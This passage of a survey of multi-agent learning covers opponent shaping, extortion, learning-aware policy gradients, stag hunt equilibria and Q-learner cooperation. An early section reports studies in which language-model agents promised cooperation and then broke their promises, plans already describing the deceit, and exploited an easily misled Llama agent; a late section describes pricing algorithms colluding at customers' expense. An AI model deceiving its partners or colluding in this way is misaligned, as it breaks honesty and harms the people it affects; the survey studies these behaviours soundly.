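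A teacher would gain little by making sacrifices to change such a default, but could predict and exploit it. The prompt sometimes had more influence than experience. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3 when the researchers added to the prompt that only its own payoff mattered.

These studies used different models, prompts and games, so they don't settle how language models in general learn about their partners. Huynh and colleagues also gave the models only ten rounds, and two of the five were versions that don't reason before answering.

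### Broken promises

Agents that can talk may also influence each other by making promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, took turns announcing what they would do, and then chose their actions. Afterwards, they saw everyone's choices and rated how much they trusted each of the others. These ratings were added to their prompts for the next round as a simple form of memory.

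The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games. One was the diner's dilemma, in which the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player always does better by ordering an expensive meal, but everyone gets 3 if they all order cheap meals and only 2 if they all order expensive ones.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. When grouped with copies of itself, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its promises in the diner's dilemma but only 15.3 per cent in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. Claude broke none in that game, but 61.9 per cent in one where somebody had to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group. In the games with the most broken promises, the models' private plans had already described over 90 per cent of the deviations.

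Experience sometimes made the models more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all its promises in the first round, 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent throughout. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its promises in the first round and over 30 per cent by the fifth.

A broken promise didn't always hurt the other players. Llama agents in the diner's dilemma usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, so they earned an average of 2.99 each.

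Llama did much worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and only 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others promised to, but the others ordered expensive ones. Letting it announce last, after hearing the others' promises, increased its losses.

The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, so the other agents didn't need to build up trust before exploiting Llama, and Llama didn't learn to protect itself after they broke their promises. This is evidence that Llama was easy to exploit, but not that the other models were teaching it.

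Claude and GPT-5.2 learned to be honest with each other but not to cooperate. At first, both usually promised to order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order expensive meals, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout.

### Beyond two-by-two games

ShapeLLM demonstrates teaching through weight updates only in two-by-two games. Studies of adaptation within the prompt cover larger groups, more actions and messages, but most don't test strategic teaching.

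Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) come closer in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. In one game, two Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

In one run, the first agent lowered its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. If the second agent stayed at 0.2, the first could earn about 0.94 in the next round by bidding 0.43, but only 0.57 by staying at 0.1. It stayed at 0.1, reasoning that the second agent would probably match its bid once it saw how low the first was willing to go.

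This is strategic teaching, but the idea came from the prompt, in which Yao and colleagues explained the benefit of lower bids and told the agents to signal with a low bid, match cooperation and punish exploitation. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium instead.

The researchers also modelled how much weight the agents gave to each other's payoffs. This weight dropped almost to zero as soon as a partner stopped cooperating, so a teacher could lose the learner's cooperation with a single selfish move. In larger groups, the agents approached the best joint outcome only if they could see each other's individual actions. When they saw only the total, they couldn't tell who was cooperating.

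## When both agents shape each other

Two extortioners who never change their strategies earn no more than two defectors. But if they keep learning, each can teach the other to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* explains why. The most profitable way to treat a naive learner is to extort it, but when two extortioners train against each other, each earns more by cooperating more. So agents that train with both naive learners and other teachers, which the paper calls "learning-aware" agents, end up cooperating with the other teachers.

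### Why two extortioners give ground

It isn't obvious why two extortioners should cooperate, since each is trying to get more than the other. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, study a family of strategies that makes the reason easier to see. Each strategy has an extortion factor and a *baseline*, which is the payoff it gets against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner's baseline is 1 and a generous player's is 3. If both players use a factor of 3, their payoff equations give

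own average payoff = (3 × partner's baseline + own baseline) / 4

Two extortioners earn 1 each. If one cooperates more and raises its baseline to 2, it earns 1.25 and its partner earns 1.75. The partner gains more, but an agent that only wants to raise its own payoff still prefers 1.25 to 1. The partner has the same incentive, and both can keep gaining this way until they earn 3 each.

An agent that wants to outscore its partner would not make this move. In small populations where the highest scorers spread, extortion can last if the extortion factor exceeds the number of other players.

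Unlike extortioners, unconditional defectors don't push others to cooperate, because cooperating with them only lowers one's own payoff. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen removed extortionate and closely similar strategies from simulated evolution, average payoffs fell in populations of every size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation. Even with extortioners, cooperation didn't always last, because unconditional cooperators could spread among generous players, and selfish strategies could then exploit them.

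### Training in a mixed population

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* first tests its account in a prisoner's dilemma simple enough to calculate every gradient exactly. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. Learning-aware agents that trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they began to cooperate.

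Learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate with each other in a population that included naive learners, but they kept defecting against each other in a group without any. Naive learners change while the agent is playing them, so the agent can find out that rewarding cooperation leads to more of it. Without them, an agent can't learn from its training how its behaviour affects what its partners later learn.

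In a mixed population of naive and learning-aware agents, a learning-aware agent that always defects can improve only by sometimes cooperating after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. This change rewards naive learners for trying cooperation. It also lets other learning-aware agents gain by cooperating with this agent, and eventually the learning-aware agents all begin their games by cooperating. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in this population either. Agents that started with it moved to policies that shape naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

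The neural-network agents that cooperated after training with COALA-PG had also learned in a mixed population. Three quarters of each agent's partners were naive learners, and the agent had to work out from a partner's play which kind it was facing. COALA-PG agents could also lead a partner trained with M-FOS to cooperate, although M-FOS agents had defected when paired with each other. When the two methods were paired, the COALA-PG agent earned 0.850 per round and the M-FOS agent 0.853, close to the 1 each would get from full cooperation.

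In the harder game, where apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods. They also zapped each other less than when they trained only against naive learners.

These populations cooperated only in part, however. Most of a learning-aware agent's partners were naive learners, and it continued to exploit them.

### Why LOLA agents had cooperated

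This account also explains an older result, in which LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without any naive learners in the population. Each LOLA agent predicts its partner's updates as if the partner were a naive learner. The prediction starts from the partner's current policy, which may already be extortionate.

The outcome depends heavily on the number of imagined updates. After one or two, the imagined partner is still close to the real one and doesn't give in to extortion, so the agent does better by cooperating. After 20, the imagined partner is much more compliant, and extortion looks profitable. Two LOLA agents that look this far ahead both try to extort and earn little.

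Low payoffs could also mean that both agents had learned to defect. To check, the researchers froze a policy from the 20-update runs and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the policy was extortionate. Adding the ordinary gradient against the partner's actual policy improved the long-sighted agents' results, as the account predicts.

### Learning within a single game

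In the experiments with mixed populations, naive learners update often and learning-aware agents update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division. Its agents are small sequence models that read the full record of the current game. They adapt to their partner in context during a game, and training changes their weights between games. Each agent can therefore be extorted because it adapts quickly within a game, while also learning more slowly, across games, how to extort others.

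The agents play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds with the same payoffs as before. Half of an agent's games are against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner is a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that treats the partner as part of the environment. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a model to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and then sets

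probability of action ∝ predicted probability × e^(β × estimated value)

where β is 0.01, so each step changes the policy only slightly. The researchers then retrain the model on the new games and repeat the process 30 times. Before any of this, the model learns from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

Agents trained with PPI or A2C learned to cooperate with each other, but they collapsed into mutual defection if they trained only against another learning agent. For PPI, this test also replaced the initial games between fixed strategies with random moves, so it changed two things at once. But A2C, which had no such initial training, collapsed too.

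Telling the agents whom they were facing also led to mutual defection. In this version, an agent received its partner's exact probabilities if the partner played a fixed strategy, or a signal that the partner was another learning agent. It no longer had to infer its partner's strategy from the game, so it had less reason to develop the in-context adaptation that a teacher can exploit. It could also treat learning agents as a separate case, which made training with them much like training without any fixed strategies.

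### Testing the steps one at a time

Weis and colleagues then tested each link in the argument separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. During a game, the agent quickly found the best response to the strategy it faced.

Next, they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt in context, and the new agent learned to exploit this to push it into unfair cooperation. The new PPI agent earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from full mutual cooperation, because its larger share came from a smaller total. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25. Extortion can earn at most just under 1.5 with these payoffs.

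Finally, Weis and colleagues paired two of the extortioners and let both keep training. During a game, each got the other to cooperate more, and the weight updates reinforced the change. The PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

In the full experiment, these stages overlapped. Partway through training, agents began each game by trying to extort their partner, and cooperation between learning agents then rose as the game went on. When the partner turned out to be a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate as tit-for-tat does, the agents mostly defected.

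The staged test is good evidence that extortion can lead to cooperation, but weaker evidence about how stable that cooperation is. Weis and colleagues prove that if a PPI agent's model predicts actual play perfectly, the result is consistent with each agent responding optimally to its own model. But the model can still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. An agent might keep cooperating because it wrongly expects defection to be punished, or keep defecting because it wrongly expects cooperation to fail.

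### Partners, payoffs and speed

Neither paper establishes how many naive or fixed partners are needed. In the exactly calculated game, any share of naive learners above zero stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium, but the neural-network experiments used shares of 75 and 50 per cent. If developers replaced naive learners for being easy to exploit, they could remove the partners that make cooperation possible among the remaining agents. Even in a diverse population, the pressure could weaken if agents could reliably identify their partners.

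Both papers use the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, under which extortion works well. Where extortion can backfire, as in Chen and Fu's example, an agent has less reason to leave mutual defection. Mutual shaping can also go badly in other games, as when two LOLA agents crash in chicken.

The two sides must also learn at suitable speeds. An agent discovers extortion by watching a partner adapt faster than it does, and stops extorting when it meets a partner that won't yield on that fast timescale. If one side is always slower, it can keep the advantage. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* predicts that a COALA-PG agent would extort a LOLA agent because it would see the LOLA agent's entire training run many times, while the LOLA agent would never see the COALA-PG agent update.

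Mistakes create another risk, because two agents that respond to each other can turn an accident into a lasting conflict. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that infer each other's intentions when moves sometimes go wrong. One agent takes an accident for hostility and retaliates. The other correctly recognises the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind, and the two can keep retaliating. Against a fixed tit-for-tat strategy, the same agent usually recovers, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs that the retaliation could change. In the games that Weis and colleagues used, agents always made the moves they chose.

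### More players and unequal power

In *Leading the Pack* (2023), Souly, Willi and colleagues extended Shaper to games with three to five players. With one shaper and several naive learners, the players usually earned more in total than in groups of only naive learners, but the advantage shrank as the group grew.

Adding shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, total payoffs were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Payoffs fell once shapers were the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In the snowdrift game, one player's work is enough to clear the road for everyone. More shapers helped there because the shapers could leave that work to a naive learner.

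In a stag hunt and a shared-resource game, most of the group had to cooperate. Groups of two shapers and one naive learner achieved this, with one shaper cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed. The training method should have made coordination easier, since the shapers in a group always trained together and Souly and colleagues selected the most successful groups, so independently developed agents might do worse. With more than two players, it is also harder to reward or punish one partner without affecting the rest.

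Unequal power doesn't necessarily prevent two players from cooperating. Suppose both use strategies from the family that Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen study, one with an extortion factor of 6 and the other with a factor of 2. Raising its own baseline by 1 earns the more demanding player about 0.45 more, but earns the other only about 0.09 more. Both still earn 3 if they raise their baselines fully, but the more demanding player gives its partner much less incentive to do so. A player that can't reward or punish the other at all can't put any pressure on it.

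### An agent that stops adapting

An extortioner could keep its gains if it stopped learning while its partner continued to adapt and cared only about its own payoff. The extortioner would then face no pressure to offer better terms, because it would no longer adapt to what its partner did.

Freezing a model's weights isn't enough to achieve this. In Weis and colleagues' staged test, the frozen agent still adapted in context, and the new agent exploited it through that adaptation. An agent must also stop learning at a policy that protects it. When Khan and colleagues froze naive learners, Shaper exploited those frozen while cooperating and settled into mutual defection with those frozen while defecting.

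The other player can refuse to adapt too, by committing to an "unbending" strategy. Against such a strategy, an extortioner earns most from an equal split. People may also refuse unfair terms, as many did in the 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. An extortioner that stops adapting therefore relies on its partner to keep learning and accept a poor deal.

### Building in reciprocity

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, take a more direct approach. Their agent doesn't have to discover extortion first, because its training objective includes an estimate of its partner's payoff. The agent predicts how its partner would respond to each of its possible actions. It then values what the partner would get by using its own payoff estimates with the roles reversed:

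cooperative value = own value + α × estimated value to partner

In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent's score is its own payoff plus α times its partner's. If it expects its partner to cooperate, it scores 3 + 3α for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it cooperates if α is above one third. If it expects its partner to defect, the scores are 4α and 1 + α, which give the same threshold. An agent with α above one third cooperates either way, so it is easy to exploit. Against a learner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the always-cooperative version averaged 0.7 per round and the learner 3.7.

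The full method therefore also trains a hostile policy by subtracting the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

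Morri and colleagues paired this teacher with a PPO learner in three small games. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number and the other gets 2 less than it. If they match, both get the number they named. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 2. The table lists the two players' combined payoff per round near the end of training.

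| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pre-trained teacher | PPO with a teacher still in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The teacher succeeded without seeing the learner's payoffs, and in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt it did almost as well while still learning. The method also worked with unequal payoffs when two of the cooperative agents played each other, though it requires both players to rank the four outcomes in the same order. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents still reached the best combined outcome when one player's payoffs were 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

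The threat of retaliation was less useful in the apple game. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, a PPO learner and the switching teacher earned 16, and a PPO learner and the always-cooperative agent earned 18. These differences are uncertain because there were only five runs and the margins of error were wide. The switching teacher got the learner to clean more, but it also attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main problem is coordinating who does what. They tested only two players, partly because with two it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

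This approach does not need a carefully mixed population, but it depends on a developer willing to build in concern for the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation earns the teacher 3 per round. An extortioner could earn nearly 3.67 from a learner that gave in completely, so a developer who cared only about its own agent's payoff might still prefer extortion.

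## Which outcomes two learning agents settle on

When neither agent tries to teach the other, the outcome depends on the game, the learning rules and where the agents start. Two such learners can end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both than another possible outcome, or never reach an equilibrium.

### Basins of attraction in the stag hunt

With the original stag hunt payoffs, a learner expects to do better by cooperating if it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 2.5 instead of 2, this threshold rises to two thirds.

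The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains how the threshold determines the basins. If both learners start above the threshold, they cooperate, each becomes more confident that the other will cooperate, and they keep cooperating. If both start below it, they end up defecting. If they start on opposite sides, the result depends on how they learn.

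Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant in both versions of the game, but which equilibrium is risk-dominant depends on the threshold. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin. When the threshold is above one half, that equilibrium is mutual defection. The payoff of 2.5 determines which equilibrium is risk-dominant, even though neither agent receives it in either equilibrium.

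Each policy-gradient learner's probability of cooperating changes at a rate proportional to how far its partner's probability is above or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is two thirds and the learners start on opposite sides of it, at 0.9 and 0.3. The first learner's probability falls faster than the second's rises, so it crosses the threshold first and both end up defecting. With small steps, the learners reach cooperation only if the average of their starting probabilities is above the threshold. If the starting probabilities are random, this happens half the time with a threshold of one half, but only 22 per cent of the time with a threshold of two thirds.

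The odds are much worse when cooperating alone is costly. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove an upper bound on the chance that policy gradient finds the efficient equilibrium from a random start. Let ε be what a learner gains by cooperating with a cooperator, divided by what it loses by cooperating with a defector. If ε is below 1, the chance is at most

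(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

The threshold is 1/(1 + ε), so this is the probability that at least one learner starts above it. The table applies the bound to a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. The last column uses the averaging rule above.

| Payoff for cooperating alone | Threshold | Upper bound on reaching cooperation | Chance with small gradient steps |
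|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also trained agents with PPO ten times on each of these four games. The agents rarely learned to cooperate, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

A developer who trains both agents can get around this by changing the game during training. Tang and colleagues draw the payoffs at random, train a pair of agents on each altered game, and then test all the pairs on the original. With *N* altered games, the chance that at least one pair learns the efficient equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, or over 99 per cent for ten games, however much an agent loses by cooperating alone. The method doesn't help a developer whose agent will interact with one trained by someone else.

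### Caring about the partner

Peysakhovich and Lerer looked for a change that one developer could make alone. They trained a *prosocial* agent to maximise

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff

In the version of the stag hunt with the payoff of 2.5, an α of 0.2 lowers the agent's threshold from two thirds to one third. If α is above 0.4, the agent prefers to cooperate even with a partner that is certain to defect. A selfish learner paired with this agent also learns to cooperate, and both earn 3. A developer who cares only about its own agent's payoff may therefore do better by making the agent care about its partner's. The agent has the same effect on its partner as Littman and Stone's Bully, which always cooperates in this game, even though the agent isn't trying to influence its partner.

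In experiments with simple stag hunts, selfish policy-gradient learners often settled on the safe outcome. Making one agent prosocial, with α at one half, helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

The results were less consistent in games on a small grid. In one, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent was enough to help, because agents that moved at random often picked mature plants by accident and learned that waiting earned more points. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and the agents had to step on it together to gain anything. An agent exploring at random usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it, and one prosocial agent made little difference. A basin of attraction in a larger game therefore also depends on how easily the agents can find the efficient outcome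 by chance.

Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a partner can exploit a prosocial agent in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, the agent would do better to be selfish if its partner can't learn to cooperate.

### Attitudes to risk

An agent that dislikes uncertainty has another reason to defect in a stag hunt. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4, cooperating alone pays nothing and defecting always pays 2. An agent that only cares about its average payoff cooperates if its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A risk-averse agent might instead value an uncertain payoff *u* at

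−log(average of e^(−*ru*)) / *r*

where a larger *r* means more risk aversion. Its threshold is then 1/(1 + e^(−2*r*)), which is 0.88 if *r* is 1.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) tested agents with different attitudes to risk in a grid version of this game. Less risk-averse pairs learned to cooperate and earned a combined total of about 60 per episode. The most risk-averse pairs settled on the safe outcome and earned about 20.

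The researchers then made one partner unreliable by sometimes replacing its move with a fixed action. The cooperative pairs' returns fell sharply, while the risk-averse pairs kept most of theirs. But these losses were percentages of what each pair had earned before, and a cooperative pair would have to lose two thirds of its return before it earned as little as a risk-averse pair. The risk-averse agents were more consistent but didn't necessarily earn more.

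Risk aversion did less harm in a cooking game where two agents had to prepare and deliver soup together. Moderately risk-averse agents learned about as well as the others. When the partner's move was replaced 30 per cent of the time, they kept 60 to 80 per cent of their performance, while less risk-averse agents kept under 40 per cent. The algorithm in these experiments calculates an equilibrium for both players at every step, so the results are better evidence of how risk aversion changes the equilibrium than of what independent learners would find.

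### Q-learners without memory

In Littman and Stone's experiments, two Q-learners without memory mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves that the long-run outcome depends on how the learners explore. He studies Q-learners whose estimates reflect only immediate payoffs, and defines the long-run outcome as where they spend nearly all their time as exploration becomes very rare.

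In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 instead of the usual 3. Under ε-greedy exploration, each learner tries the action it estimates to be worse with a small fixed probability. Two defectors can discover mutual cooperation only if both try cooperating in the same round, whereas one learner's experiments with defection can end cooperation. As the exploration probability approaches zero, the learners therefore always settle on mutual defection.

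Under the logit rule, a learner is less likely to try an action the further its estimated value falls below the other action's. Two defectors estimate defection at 1 and cooperation at 0, a gap of 1. If both try cooperation at once, they earn 4 and their estimates for cooperation rise by 4 times the learning rate. They may need several of these joint trials in a row, because an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing and loses the progress it made. Cooperators estimate cooperation at 4 and defection at 1, a gap of 3. Their first trial of defection is the least likely, since it earns 5 and makes the next one more likely.

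The learners end up cooperating if the gaps in all the joint trials, added up over both players, come to less than the gap that protects cooperation. In symbols, the condition is

2 × Σ (*P* − *q*_l) < *R* − *P*

where *R* and *P* are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and *q*_l is the estimate for cooperation before the *l*th joint trial. The sum runs until that estimate reaches *P*. In our example, the right-hand side is 3.

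| Learning rate | Joint trials needed | Sum of the gaps | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.0 | Cooperation |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | Cooperation |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.7 | Defection |
| 0.05 | 6 | 6.4 | Defection |

Agents with high learning rates cooperate because one or two lucky rounds are enough to change their behavior. With the usual payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, however, no learning rate guarantees cooperation. The agents end up defecting if the rate is below one third, and may end up either cooperating or defecting if it is above that.

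The payoff for defecting against a cooperator doesn't appear in the condition. In the textbook theory of repeated games, where players can threaten to defect forever, that payoff matters, but the payoff for cooperating with a defector doesn't.

Learners that keep exploring at a constant rate can end up cooperating a good deal, even with ε-greedy exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza describe how this happens in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. While both learners are cooperating, one tries defection, finds that it yields a high reward and keeps defecting. The other soon defects too, and their estimates of defection's value fall. Because they now rarely cooperate, their estimates of cooperation's value hardly change and still reflect the time when both were cooperating. Once defection's estimated value falls below cooperation's, they go back to cooperating, and the cycle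 repeats.

The two learners cooperate because their estimates are out of date in the same way, not because either is rewarding or punishing the other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycles disappear if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance because it sees what the action it didn't take would have earned.

### Q-learners that remember the last round

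A learner that remembers the previous round can make its cooperation depend on what happened in it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) lists only three strategies that can be stable when both learners use the same one, and tit-for-tat is not among them. The three are always defect, grim trigger (which cooperates only after mutual cooperation) and win-stay, lose-shift (which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice last time).

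In the game with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, a learner that defects against a cooperating win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 5 instead of 4. In the next round both defect, so the learner earns 1 instead of 4, and then they cooperate again. Defecting therefore gains 1 now and loses 3 one round later, which is a net loss if the discount factor δ is above one third. With the usual payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, the gain and the later loss are both 2, so any discounting makes defection profitable and win-stay, lose-shift is never an equilibrium.

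Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can get from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. With δ at 0.6 in our example, this takes three steps:

1. Both learners defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5, the discounted value of earning 1 forever. If their initial estimate for cooperating in that situation is higher, they eventually try it.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 5.3. If their initial estimate for cooperating there is higher than that, they switch again.
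3. They cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 10.

The learners must therefore start out optimistic about actions they haven't tried. The proof also covers learners that explore, as long as exploration and the learning rate are small enough. Neural-network learners followed a similar path in experiments.

However, the two players in the proof share one table of estimates, so they always change strategy together. A learner with its own table might try cooperating while its partner still defects, and learn that cooperating brings a lower reward than defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners keep switching between strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

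Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study Q-learners that learn separately and never stop exploring. These learners never settle permanently, so the researchers measure how much time they spend on each pair of strategies. A run of unusual payoffs can reverse the order of a learner's value estimates for two actions, and is more likely to do so when the estimates are close. The learners therefore spend more time on strategies whose chosen actions have estimated values well above those of the alternatives.

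We can apply this idea to our example if we ignore the effect of exploration on payoffs. Against a constant defector, cooperating once lowers a learner's payoff by 1. Against a win-stay, lose-shift partner, defecting once lowers it by 3δ − 1. Cooperation therefore has the larger lead if δ is above two thirds, a stricter condition than the one third needed for equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer derive a more exact boundary that predicted well which simulations would be mostly cooperative. Defection remains a possible outcome in any case. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that always defecting is stable for learners with one round of memory whatever their exploration rate, while unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium.

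### Compared with people

In a preliminary report, *Q-Learning to Cooperate* (2018), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found settings in which Q-learners cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time. The learners almost never learned grim trigger, since one accidental defection could trap both players in mutual defection for a long time. Cooperation fell when the learners were extremely patient.

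*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture by comparing Q-learners with people in the same twelve games. The games combined three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. Players got 25 each if both defected, and a lone defector got 50 while its partner got 12. Q-learners with standard learning settings cooperated less than people in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 40 and the discount factor was 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 per cent.

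The algorithms did this badly despite having far more practice than people. Their training ended only when neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total, whereas the human averages include the rounds in which people were still learning. When made to explore much more, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in the two games with the highest discount factor and a payoff of at least 40. In most of the other games, the extra exploration made them cooperate less.

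The algorithms that cooperated often used different strategies from people. People mostly chose tit-for-tat or grim trigger, while the algorithms used tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, or a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players using this third strategy alternate forever between cooperating and defecting. This strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common when each algorithm trained with many partners instead of one, so the strategies partly reflect how the researchers paired the learners.

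### What learning can reach

By the folk theorem, a classic result in game theory, patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version for learning agents in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player could average a payoff close to 4 and the other close to 1.5, if both are patient enough and remember enough rounds. Q-learners whose initial estimates are close enough to those of the corresponding equilibrium will keep playing it with high probability. The result also covers several kinds of gradient learning.

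The theorem doesn't establish how likely any of these outcomes is. Each has a basin of attraction, but the basin may be so small that learners would reach the outcome only if somebody deliberately chose their starting estimates.

### When cooperation harms others

An outcome that is efficient for the agents can be bad for everyone else. Suppose two sellers with no costs compete each round for one customer, who will pay up to 6 and buys from the cheaper seller. If they charge the same price, each gets the sale half the time. If they can charge only 6 or 2, their average payoffs match those of the original stag hunt, and "cooperating" means charging 6. When both cooperate instead of defecting, their combined income rises from 2 to 6, and the customer pays the extra 4. Prosocial rewards would help these sellers coordinate on the high price. If the lower price is 5 instead of 2, undercutting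 becomes profitable and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price. As Kasberger and colleagues describe the result, prices dropped after one program undercut the other and then gradually rose again, as they would if the programs were punishing each other. Bertrand and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. Meylahn and Schäfer write that such collusion is probably legal under current antitrust law.

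Critics question whether the programs learn to punish. In most simulations, the programs explore less over time, and some economists argue that the apparent punishments are a by-product of this. High prices may be left over from when the programs stopped experimenting. Meylahn and Schäfer answer part of this criticism. Their learners never stop exploring and can still cooperate most of the time, but the study covers only the prisoner's dilemma. Another objection is that the result depends on what the programs can observe. Kasberger and colleagues describe a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices quickly fell to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged.

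High prices would still be harmful if the learners didn't punish each other. The cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe also raise prices, and a regulator that looked only for threats would miss them. In their model of online advertising auctions, learners can divide the market by bidding only on the keywords they value most. They suggest that a market's operator could prevent this by telling the learners enough about what their other options would have earned.

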